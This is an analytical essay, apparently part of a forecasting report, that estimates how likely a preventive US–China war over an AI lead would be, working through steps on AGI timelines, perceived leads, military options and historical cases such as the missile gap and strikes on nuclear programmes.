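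Whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2034 matters little for step one, since both dates fall well before 2040. Only a very long stall or a deliberate halt would keep AGI from looking near by then. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so anyone using their numbers has to subtract something for that possibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. A slowdown of a year or two would barely change the probability of step one, though it could change what happens afterwards.

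### How a government would judge who is ahead

Step two is that, once AGI is near, at least one of the two governments believes the other country is ahead. A government could judge this by looking at its rival's AI models, counting its chips, or sending spies.

Models are the easiest to compare, because companies release many of them to the public. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about seven months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. A seven-month gap matters more when progress is faster. If American companies doubled their speed and Chinese companies stayed seven months behind, the gap would equal fourteen months of progress at the old rate. Chinese officials might then feel they were falling further behind, even though the delay had not changed.

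Public comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that, apart from one jump, progress hadn't sped up. The Chinese government might therefore underestimate the American lead if it relied on public information rather than a spy inside Anthropic. American officials have the same difficulty with unreleased Chinese models.

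Chips are physical objects, so they should be easier to count. The AI Futures Project still considers 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power, but admits that it doesn't have a great sense of the current figure. Smuggling is one complication. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, relays a Bloomberg report that advanced Nvidia chips not approved by the United States for export to China had turned up in at least two data centres linked to a company that Washington has since blacklisted. According to the digest, Nvidia had already stopped selling AI chips to China and has now stopped shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. American estimates of Chinese computing power are too low if smuggling is common. If the new restrictions work, Beijing will have more reason to think it is behind.

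Even good information can be hard to interpret. Rendall and colleagues describe existing measurements of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong, and add that a state might not know that its rival's hackers had already compromised its systems. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps regards this uncertainty as the main danger. She argues that a long, ambiguous period before AGI would give states many chances to misjudge each other, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Her view seems optimistic about transparency, given how much Anthropic removed from a report it had invited.

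The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 is the best-known case of a perceived lead that did not exist. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence soon predicted that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting about how quickly his factories were producing missiles. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the armed services interpreted the incomplete evidence differently. The Air Force gave the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

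In 1961, photographs from new reconnaissance satellites led American intelligence to cut its estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, while the United States had dozens. For roughly four years, many American officials had wrongly believed that the United States was falling behind.

A belief like that would satisfy step two, so the step is easier to meet than the real gap would suggest. Satellites eventually corrected the mistake because missile launch sites are hard to hide. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but reveal little about the models inside, so a false belief about AI could last longer. The case is more reassuring about the later steps, since the United States responded by building more missiles and did not attack.

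It is still possible that neither government would think it was behind. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Chinese experts, he writes, care as much about putting AI to use across the economy as about having the best model, and they think that freely available Chinese models, although less powerful, will win users around the world. If each government judges the race by what its own country does well, both could believe they are winning.

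### Whether a lead could become decisive

Step three is that the lagging state's top leaders think it more likely than not that the lead is decisive or will be within five years. The leaders could be wrong, but their advisers would presumably consider the same arguments as scholars, so it helps to know how strong those arguments are.

The main reason to fear a decisive lead, given by Hendrycks and colleagues, is that AI doing AI research could make a small lead grow. METR's findings are some evidence that this process has begun, although people still direct the research at Anthropic and use AI mainly as an assistant. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half gave at least even odds to a dramatic acceleration in technological progress once AI outperforms people at most tasks. They thought progress could be more than ten times as fast within five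 years of that point.

Faster research would also have to produce something that defeats nuclear weapons. Fearon's doubts about this rest largely on how the threatened state would respond. His chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues lists many countermeasures, most of which do not require AGI:

- It could build decoys, so that an attacker would have to find and destroy far more targets.
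- If the oceans became transparent, it could move its missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Qinghai in China, out of reach of the forces that hunt them.
- It could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks more thoroughly and rely on printed tables of random codes.
- Against a missile shield, it could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or hide weapons on the seabed.

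Russia seems to have done something like this already. Fearon notes that Russian worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that a missile shield could not stop.

The attacker would also need nearly everything to work the first time. Suppose, for illustration, that a disarming strike depends on 1,000 components, each of which works 99.9% of the time. If failures are independent and any one of them ruins the strike, the chance of success is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A real attacker could build in spare capacity, and Fearon allows that minor failures might be tolerable. But he argues that without realistic rehearsals, even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the odds for its government. He also cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from enough sensors to find every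 weapon may be beyond any computer.

A large advantage in conventional weapons would not let the leading state dictate terms either. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the states bid by running a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, and a government fighting for its survival would care a great deal.

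The argument is less convincing about timing. Fearon says that the speed of countermeasures would depend on political and organisational circumstances. New submarines and missiles take years to build, and a lagging state might fear that the leading state would gain a decade's worth of progress before they were ready. But the leading state would also face delays, because it would have to turn its AI's ideas into factories, weapons and trained forces. Fearon expects this to involve thousands of decisions that AGI cannot eliminate. Some defences, such as decoys and disconnected computers, are also much quicker to put in place than a system that can find every submarine. Fearon is probably right that a state with well-protected nuclear forces could keep its deterrent for at least the five years that step three considers, although a state with a small or poorly hidden arsenal would have more to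 fear.

A lead could also disappear through theft. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived, and current security at AI companies gives that view some support. In August the AI Futures Project doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had the protection needed against organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees. Lifland and colleagues expect that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the finished model.

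However, China would need chips to run a stolen model. If it had 12% of the world's AI computing power, it could run far fewer copies than the United States, and the American copies would keep improving after the theft. China's leaders would also have to trust that their spies could steal the next model. Theft would make a lead smaller and shorter, but a government that relied on theft would be vulnerable to a single improvement in American security.

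Mazarr is doubtful for a different reason. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps over a long period, faster in some fields than in others, and many of its benefits to take years to become usable products or weapons. If so, the lagging state would never face a single moment when its rival gained an absolute advantage. METR's later findings make a long period somewhat less likely, but they don't contradict his claim that progress will be uneven. A doubling of progress on well-defined tasks is weak evidence of how quickly a military could use the results.

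### What officials appear to believe

Mazarr reports that, according to most accounts of official Chinese thinking, Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual and do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project had predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and give very high priority to acquiring computing power. In August it found no sign of this, though it noted that its forecasters aren't experts on China.

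This evidence consists mostly of what experts say, and the views of a few top leaders may differ. It also describes a time when most forecasters still thought AGI was some way off, whereas step three assumes that AGI is near and that the lagging state already believes it is behind. Chinese leaders could be calm today and still become frightened under those conditions, so the probability for step three should be higher than current Chinese opinion suggests.

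American officials talk about AI in more dramatic terms. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note. Neither statement proves that the speaker believes a lead would be decisive, since a commission may exaggerate to win funding and a president to win votes. But Chinese leaders hear these statements and might conclude that the United States intends to use AI to dominate them.

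The difference matters because either country can be the lagging state in the running example. If the United States were behind, its leaders might conclude that the lead was decisive sooner than Chinese leaders would in the same position. Suppose, for illustration, that China is the lagging state in 90% of the futures in which the first two steps occur, and the United States in 10%. If Chinese leaders had a 20% chance of thinking the lead decisive and American leaders had a 60% chance, the overall probability of step three would be 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 24%.

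Governments could also deliberately reduce this fear. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn about an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. A country that expected such preparations to work would be less likely to see a rival's lead as decisive.

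### Illustrative ranges for the three steps

The running example uses wide ranges. The numbers are invented, but the evidence gives reasons for choosing them.

| Step | Illustrative range |
|---|---|
| 1. AGI nears by the end of 2040 | 0.3–0.9 |
| 2. One state is seen to lead, given step 1 | 0.5–0.9 |
| 3. The lead looks decisive, given steps 1 and 2 | 0.1–0.7 |

The low end of step one starts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. They gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it does come this century, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, which implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The example defines AGI less strictly and also counts cases in which the panel expects AGI by 2042, so 0.3 is a reasonable minimum. The high end, 0.9, is based on the AI Futures Project's estimates. If AI that can automate all white-collar work has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028,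 another 13 years should bring the probability close to 1. The remaining 10% allows for a long stall or an effective international halt.

For step two, the estimate of 0.9 assumes that something like today's American lead persists until AGI is near. Even if it doesn't, one government might wrongly believe it is behind, as many American officials did in the late 1950s. The low estimate, 0.5, applies if copying has nearly closed the gap or if each government uses a measure that favours its own country.

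Step three gets 0.1 if leaders find Fearon's countermeasures convincing and continue to see progress as gradual. The high end, 0.7, matches Delaney's estimate of the chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Step three assumes only that AGI is near and that one country seems to be ahead, which is less alarming, so his figure makes more sense as a maximum than as a best guess. Very fast progress would push all three steps towards their high ends.

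The high estimate for step three is seven times the low one, compared with three times for step one and less than twice for step two. Better information about what Chinese leaders expect from AGI would therefore narrow the overall estimate more than another forecast of when AGI will arrive.

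## Probabilities for a usable military option and a decision to attack

Step four of the chain is a plan for an overt attack that could delay the leading state's most advanced AI work by at least six months, and step five is the decision to carry it out. A government that fears its rival's lead may have no good way to stop it. Even with a workable plan, the government may prefer living beside a stronger rival to fighting a nuclear power. The evidence on step four is mostly argument about how AI projects work. Step five has more historical evidence, but very little of it involves two nuclear-armed states.

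### What an attack would have to achieve

The minimum delay for step four is six months, which may be too short to make an attack worthwhile. If the lagging state is seven months behind and both countries advance at the same speed, delaying the leading state by six months would still leave the lagging state one month behind, while a twelve-month delay would put it five months ahead. But the leading state could respond by bombing the lagging state's data centres. If each attack caused a six-month delay, the lagging state would be seven months behind again and might also be at war.

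An attacker therefore needs a plan for the time it gains. It could try to catch up, or protect its nuclear forces with the countermeasures that Fearon describes. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that a rival might accept the risk of escalation if a limited attack could destroy enough infrastructure to remove the American lead. Removing the lead is harder than causing a six-month delay, unless the lead is very small.

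The value of a delay also depends on when it comes. A six-month delay matters little if AI is improving slowly, but could matter a great deal if AI is rapidly improving itself. Planners would have to judge this in advance and could easily get it wrong.

### How easy AI projects are to stop

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotaging a rival's AI project is relatively easy, and their theory of mutual assured AI malfunction depends on this. They believe the AI superpowers already face the threat of sabotage, which they compare to nuclear deterrence.

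Their main argument is that protecting data centres is slow and expensive. No country can currently defend above-ground ones against hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A buried data centre would also be hard to cool, and very hard to expand if the next generation of AI needed ten times as many chips. Hackers and disloyal employees would remain a threat, and rivals could sabotage the site during the years of construction or threaten something else the leading state values.

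This is a good argument that a determined enemy could damage a large data centre. It's less convincing about how long the damage would hold back a whole country, because researchers would keep their knowledge and copies of the AI models could survive elsewhere. The leading state could also switch chips from serving ordinary customers to research.

How much an attack delays a country depends heavily on how its chips are distributed. Suppose that progress is proportional to computing power, that a country has spread its computing power evenly over ten sites, and that an attack destroys three of them. Progress slows by 30%, so the country needs 20 months to lose six months of progress. If it replaces the lost computing power after a year, it loses only 3.6 months, and the attack falls short of the standard in step four. But if a single site holds 70% of the computing power, destroying that site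 sets the country back six months in less than nine months. In practice, the most advanced training might depend on one very large site even in a country with many others.

Katzke and Futerman note that extreme security measures would probably require a state to centralise its AI development, which would make it more vulnerable to a single attack. A government might therefore have to choose between protecting its AI development from spies and protecting it from missiles.

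Strategists also disagree about whether a leading state should protect its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues favour formal understandings not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. They worry that a rival could conclude from even a rumour of fortification that a bid for dominance had begun. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, which would make an attack less useful.

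Greater resilience could lower the probability of step four, but a sudden effort to move computers underground might raise the probability of step three and tempt the rival to attack before the work was complete. Much probably depends on timing. Spreading out data centres and storing spare equipment would look like ordinary prudence if done years before AGI seems near, but not if rushed through during a crisis.

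Some obstacles depend little on how well the leading state protects itself. An ocean separates the United States and China, and the target country could mistake a conventional long-range missile for a nuclear one. The attacker also needs good intelligence, although this may be the easier problem for China. Delaney doubts that American security is good enough to stop Chinese spies from following technical developments in American projects.

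Rendall and colleagues cite conflicting opinions about whether cyberattacks would work, and they think eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible. Step four requires only a delay, so it could happen even if elimination is not feasible. Effective cyberattacks would not necessarily make step four more likely, because it requires an overt armed attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe physical attacks on data centres as "likely unnecessary".

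Planners would have to estimate in advance how much delay an attack would cause, and recent experience suggests that this is hard even after an attack. After the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Pentagon's intelligence agency initially estimated a setback of a few months. Within two weeks, a Pentagon spokesman put it at one to two years. Enrichment plants are better understood than AI research, so planners might be able to tell their leaders only that an attack could cause a delay of unknown length.

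### The formal condition for preventive war

A simple model shows when an attack would make sense to the lagging state. There are two periods. In the first, the lagging state can attack or wait. In the second, the leading state is stronger, and the two either agree on how to divide whatever they are competing for or fight over it. The model needs four numbers, each a percentage of the total value at stake:

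- *p* is the share that the lagging state could expect to win by fighting now.
- *q* is the smaller share that it could expect to win by fighting later.
- *c* is what a war now would cost the lagging state.
- *k* is what a war later would cost the leading state.

If the lagging state attacks now, it can expect *p* − *c*. If it waits, the leading state could fight later and expect 100 − *q* − *k*. The leading state will not settle for less than that, so the most it would let the lagging state keep is *q* + *k*. It might promise more today, but once it was stronger it would do better by breaking the promise. The lagging state therefore prefers war to any promise it can believe when

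*p* − *c* > *q* + *k*, or equivalently *p* − *q* > *c* + *k*.

The expected shift in power must exceed the joint cost of war. Patell and Guest cite a well-known 2006 analysis by the political scientist Robert Powell to show that a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other.

A hypothetical example with three variations shows how nuclear weapons affect this condition. In it, the lagging state would win 50% of the stakes by fighting now.

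| Situation | Attack now (*p* − *c*) | Most it can keep by waiting (*q* + *k*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| War would be conventional | 50 − 10 = 40 | 20 + 10 = 30 | Attack |
| War could become nuclear, now or later | 50 − 40 = 10 | 20 + 40 = 60 | Wait |
| War could become nuclear now, but the lead will defeat the lagging state's deterrent | 50 − 40 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Attack |

Nuclear weapons discourage a preventive attack in two ways. They make war more destructive for the attacker, and they give the stronger state a reason to leave the weaker one alone later. A decisive AI lead would remove only the second reason not to attack, so the prospect of such a lead could make an attack rational even at the risk of nuclear war.

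But leaders would have to be very confident that the lead was decisive. If they thought the second and third rows were equally likely, waiting would be worth 30 on average and attacking only 10. With these numbers, they should attack only if they put the chance of a decisive lead above about 83%. Step three requires them only to think a decisive lead more likely than not, so a government could meet that standard and still be far from wanting war.

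Among many other simplifications, the model treats a war now as if it would settle the matter, though an attack that only delayed the leading state for six months would be worth less. It also assumes that leaders weigh costs and probabilities consistently. Some might attack despite poor odds because they couldn't bear losing their independence, and others might hold back despite good odds because they didn't trust the intelligence. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language summary of a paper, likewise suggests that uncertainty about AGI might increase the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

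### RAND's framework and its verdict

The RAND study by Burdette and Demelash covers similar ground without a formula. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, quotes the four variables in its framework:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- the effectiveness of different preventive strategies
- the costs of those strategies
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems

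The last variable is whether the state expects war anyway. A state that expects to fight its rival eventually loses less by starting the war now, because waiting would not spare it the fighting. German leaders reasoned this way in 1914. A Chinese government that saw war over Taiwan as unavoidable might reason similarly about American AI, whereas one that expected decades of uneasy peace would have more to lose by attacking.

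According to the passage quoted in Import AI, the odds of a preventive attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Import AI points out that advisers could therefore make an attack more likely by explaining to policymakers how powerful AI might become.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and the study's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. This conclusion is about the whole event, so it doesn't directly support a tiny probability at step five. It presumably reflects doubts about whether leaders will see AGI as decisive and whether an attack would work. Steps three and four already account for those doubts, so step five mainly covers the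 costs of an attack and the apparent inevitability of conflict.

### The record of preventive attacks

The closest historical comparison is with attacks on nuclear programmes, which also aim to stop a rival from gaining a powerful technology. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack, and to seriously consider attacking, when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the country seeking the weapons was highly autocratic.

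Including attacks that governments considered but did not carry out helps with step five, because a list of attacks alone would show that preventive attacks happen but not how often leaders decide against them. Cases in which leaders seriously considered an attack are closer to step five, where a frightened government has a plan of attack available. The match is imperfect, because a government might consider an attack without believing it would work, and secret discussions that ended quickly may have left no record.

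American deliberations in 1963 and 1964 over whether to attack China's nuclear programme are among the best documented. John F. Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would help to stop the programme or accept American action against it. Nikita Khrushchev was not interested. In 1964, a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power and that an unprovoked attack would do more harm than good. Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that September that they would rather see China test a bomb than attack its facilities at that time, and China tested one the next month.

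Two details of that decision are relevant to AI. The officials decided against an attack partly because they did not think the shift in power would be decisive, which would count as a failure at step three of the chain. They also agreed to reconsider attacking the nuclear facilities if the United States was already fighting China for other reasons. A war over Taiwan could likewise lead a government to reconsider attacking data centres, though the running example mostly excludes that case.

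The Soviet Union considered attacking the same programme five years later, after fighting on its border with China. In August 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. By then China had a small nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union was far stronger and bordered China, but it did not attack.

States have been more willing to attack when their target had no nuclear weapons. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and other targets, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran could retaliate with missiles but not with nuclear weapons.

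These cases are a poor guide to a contest between the United States and China. The attackers in 1981, 2007 and 2025 had stronger forces than their targets, whereas a state that attacked to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead would often be the weaker one. A reactor or enrichment plant can also look like part of a weapons programme, while a data centre may do mostly civilian work. However, an attack on AI could have a larger benefit, because a single new nuclear power can deter its enemies but usually cannot dominate them.

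No state has made a preventive attack in peacetime on a nuclear-armed rival's nuclear programme, but this is only limited reassurance because there were few opportunities. Three serious candidates were American officials' discussions of preventive war against the Soviet Union in the late 1940s and early 1950s, the American deliberations over China, and the Soviet threat to China in 1969. If these were independent trials, zero attacks in three would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true probability of attack as high as 63% per opportunity. A common rule for small samples adds one imaginary case with an attack and one without, which gives an estimate of 20%.

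That figure is only a rough estimate. China had no bomb when American officials decided against an attack in September 1964, and the Soviet Union had none for part of the earlier period, so the three cases understate how much nuclear weapons deter. Choosing different cases would also change the figure. The calculation shows only that the absence of past attacks can't, by itself, justify a probability close to zero.

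### Would a nuclear power attack another over AI?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that fear of a decisive lead would cause a preventive war. Policymakers have never seen a superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack may not eliminate the rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless.

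Only the last of these doubts belongs in step five. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence have probably not met the standard in step three, and doubts about what an attack could achieve belong in step four. That last doubt is still strong, because a government would have to explain to its own people, and to countries whose support it needed, why it had bombed a company's computers and risked a nuclear war.

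Rendall and colleagues also cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a counterexample to their own doubts, because the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war rather than accept that a rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think states would be especially likely to take similar risks over AI if a rival's systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly.

The Cuban missile crisis shows that leaders may run enormous risks over a shift in power. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy thought the odds of war were between one in three and even. Many of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured attacking the missiles, but he imposed a naval blockade instead. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret undertaking to remove American missiles from Turkey. In the running example, a crisis that ended this way would count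 as a failure at step five. The case is therefore better evidence that a race to AGI could produce a frightening confrontation than that one side would bomb the other.

Blockades and ultimatums might work less well against an AI program than they did against Soviet missiles in Cuba. American reconnaissance planes could photograph the missiles being withdrawn, but a government that promised to stop training a model could continue in secret, so its rival might have less confidence in a settlement.

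Katzke and Futerman give reasons to expect an attack. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence, namely that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If these assumptions are true, they argue, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might judge that they could keep a limited conventional or cyber attack from becoming an all-out war. Having a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, because the attacker might expect a milder response.

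They conclude that the United States could avoid a significant risk of great-power war only if one of three conditions held:

- Its nuclear-armed rivals had not grasped what superintelligence could do.
- It could mislead them about how close it was.
- China thought its own chance of winning the race was good enough that it would not risk an attack.

They think the second condition is very unlikely, since a project of this size would be visible in its use of energy, supply chains and staff. The third would require a dangerously close race. They also describe a dilemma over espionage, in which China may be able to keep up if it can steal American research and may attack if it can't.

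The list of conditions omits other reasons a frightened rival might hold back. It might expect an attack to fail, trust the leading state not to exploit its advantage, or fear nuclear retaliation more than domination. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that full-scale nuclear retaliation would be about as threatening to the attacker as an American superintelligence. They show that an attack could be rational, but not that it would be likely.

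It is still the right kind of evidence for step five, because it assumes that the rival believes in a decisive lead. Many doubts about AI-driven war don't rest on that assumption. For example, an analyst who thinks war is unlikely because Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence could agree with Katzke and Futerman about what those leaders would do if they changed their minds.

Simulations provide a little more evidence. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which players who fell behind regularly entered direct military conflict. In the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, participants who were more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend action against China's AI progress. Players know that nobody will die if they choose badly, so such games probably exaggerate how readily leaders would use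 force. They are more useful for showing which beliefs make people more willing to use it.

### Whether reassurance could prevent an attack

The lagging state's decision also depends on what it expects the leading state to do with its power. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show restraint, by which they mean choosing not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if it had AI that made this easy.

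They discuss two ways to make such a commitment believable. A costly signal is an action that a state with aggressive plans would find too damaging to its interests, or one that changes the state's later incentives. For example, the United States could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. A foreclosure guarantee would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to crush its adversaries, even if it later wanted to.

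Both are difficult because the leading state's power and intentions could change. If a decisive lead were enormously valuable, an aggressive government might make any promise, wait until it was strong enough to break it, and accept the damage to its reputation. Other countries normally punish a broken promise by refusing to work with the government that broke it, but that may not matter to a government that no longer needs their cooperation. American voters might not punish it either, especially if they benefited. Even a sincere president will eventually leave office, and might become more ambitious as dominance came within reach.

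Patell and Guest therefore think restraint would be hard to make credible if a decisive American lead were certain. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which adversaries are unsure about American capabilities and intentions. The reassurance might also need to last only until the adversary caught up or found other protection.

The earlier example shows why partial reassurance could be enough. Suppose the lagging state's leaders are 90% sure that the lead will be decisive. Waiting is then worth 6 (10% of 60) and attacking is worth 10, so they attack. Now suppose they also see a 10% chance that a dominant rival would leave them with the same 60. Waiting is now worth 11.4, so they do not attack. A small change in trust matters here because the two options were already close. If the leaders greatly preferred war, or would not stake their survival on a one-in-ten chance, reassurance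 would have to be much stronger.

Mazarr prefers an approach similar to mutual assured AI malfunction, but with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats to attack each other's AI. The two approaches may conflict in practice, since a government that keeps threatening its rival's data centres will find it hard to persuade the rival of its peaceful intentions. But a state that gives up the threat must trust assurances it cannot fully check.

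Diplomacy could help if it dealt with these fears directly. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to begin a dialogue on AI, and Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. Such a channel could stop an accident or a rogue system from looking like a deliberate attack. It would do less to reassure a government that feared permanent domination, and neither country has accepted limits on how far ahead it may get.

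The US and Chinese governments have some common interests. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that no country can manage the most serious AI risks alone and that AI safety should be an important topic in high-level talks with the United States. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that adding shared dangers, such as AI that escapes human control, could create conditions for cooperation. But the same danger could also give a state a reason to attack. If Chinese leaders thought an American company was about to lose control of a superintelligence, a promise that the US government meant no harm would do little to reassure them.

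### From an attack to a war

To estimate the probability of a preventive war, a forecaster needs a sixth step, the probability that, given an overt attack, the fighting causes at least 1,000 battle deaths within a year.

The historical cases had different outcomes. Syria did not retaliate when Israel bombed its reactor in 2007. The fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025 lasted 12 days and, according to Iranian officials, killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, many of them civilians. That toll is close to the threshold, so whether the conflict met it could depend on which deaths a researcher counted. After the United States bombed Iran, Iran gave warning and then fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed within days, but the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme remained unresolved.

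A nuclear-armed state could retaliate far more heavily than Syria or Iran. It would also be under great pressure to do so, because failing to respond to an attack on its territory might invite another. But both governments would know that each round of retaliation brought them closer to nuclear war, so they might stop after one exchange.

The probability of step six, that an attack leads to war, must be estimated for the attacks leaders would actually order. If Katzke and Futerman are right that a rival would attack because it expected to keep the war limited, many of the attacks most likely to escalate would never happen. This should lower the estimate somewhat, though leaders have often been wrong about how long a war would last. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. That would make war less likely after an attack,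 but it could also make leaders more willing to order one, so the forecaster might have to lower the probability of step six and raise that of step five.

### Illustrative ranges for the last steps

The running example uses these invented figures:

| Step | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| 4. A military option exists, given steps 1 to 3 | 0.1–0.5 |
| 5. Leaders choose force, given steps 1 to 4 | 0.03–0.2 |
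| 6. The attack becomes a war, given steps 1 to 5 (optional) | 0.5 |

The low estimate for step four, 0.1, applies if the leading state has spread out its computing power and can recover quickly, so planners would rarely promise a six-month delay. The high estimate, 0.5, applies if the most advanced work depends on a few vulnerable sites. I keep it at 0.5 despite the confidence of Hendrycks and colleagues because much of the sabotage they describe would not be an overt attack, and because delaying a country's AI programme is harder than damaging a data centre.

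For step five, the low end of 0.03 reflects the danger of nuclear retaliation and the lack of any peacetime precedent. The high end of 0.2 allows for leaders who are convinced they face permanent domination and believe they can keep the fighting limited. Delaney's 60% probability of Chinese action of any kind fits this range if between one in twenty and one in three of those campaigns would include overt force.

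Together, steps four and five give a probability between 0.3% and 10% that a state which already thinks its rival's lead is decisive will attack. The 0.5 for step six, which halves the probability of an attack from the first five steps, is little more than a guess. A forecaster who expected quick restraint or heavy retaliation could reasonably choose a very different value.

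## Steps that depend on the same causes

The probabilities of the five steps tend to move together. If AI progress became very fast, for example, a lead would probably look both larger and more dangerous. A forecaster who estimates each probability from how things look today and then multiplies them will miss this. The result can be several times too low or, in some circumstances, too high.

### Speed and hostility

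The speed of AI progress probably affects more of the steps than any other factor. When progress is fast, being a few months behind means a large gap in capability, so the lagging state is more likely to notice the gap and fear that it will become decisive.

The speed of AI progress also affects the decision to attack, even among leaders who already fear a decisive lead. Leaders who meet the standard in step three might be 55% sure that the lead is decisive after years of gradual progress, but 95% sure after a sudden acceleration. Delaney expects the strength of China's convictions to determine how far it would escalate, so leaders who are 95% sure should be much more willing to use force.

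Leaders might also feel they had less time. In the RAND exercises on the arrival of AGI, Predd and colleagues found that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond. Some participants wanted an aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. A government in such a hurry may skip the meetings where someone could have persuaded its leaders not to attack.

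Hostility between the two states is another shared cause. A hostile government is more likely to assume the worst about a rival's secret projects, to have war plans ready, and to dismiss promises of restraint. Hostility and speed are also connected. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

### The running example in two cases

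The running example has two invented cases. In the fast case, AI progress accelerates sharply near AGI, and in the slow case it stays gradual. Given that AGI nears (step one), the fast case has a probability of 30% and the slow case 70%. The figures for the other steps are also invented and lie within the illustrative ranges already given.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| 2. One state is seen to lead | 0.9 | 0.5 |
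| 3. The lead looks decisive | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 4. A military option exists | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5. Leaders choose force | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| All four steps | 6.3% | 0.06% |

The example assumes that the steps are independent within each case. Once we know that progress is fast, learning that one step has happened doesn't change the probability of the others. This requires each figure to be the chance that a step would happen if the occasion for it arose. The 0.2 for step five, for example, is the chance that leaders in the fast case would attack if they had both the fear and the means.

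The probability of an attack, given step one, is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

0.3 × 6.3% + 0.7 × 0.06% = 1.93%.

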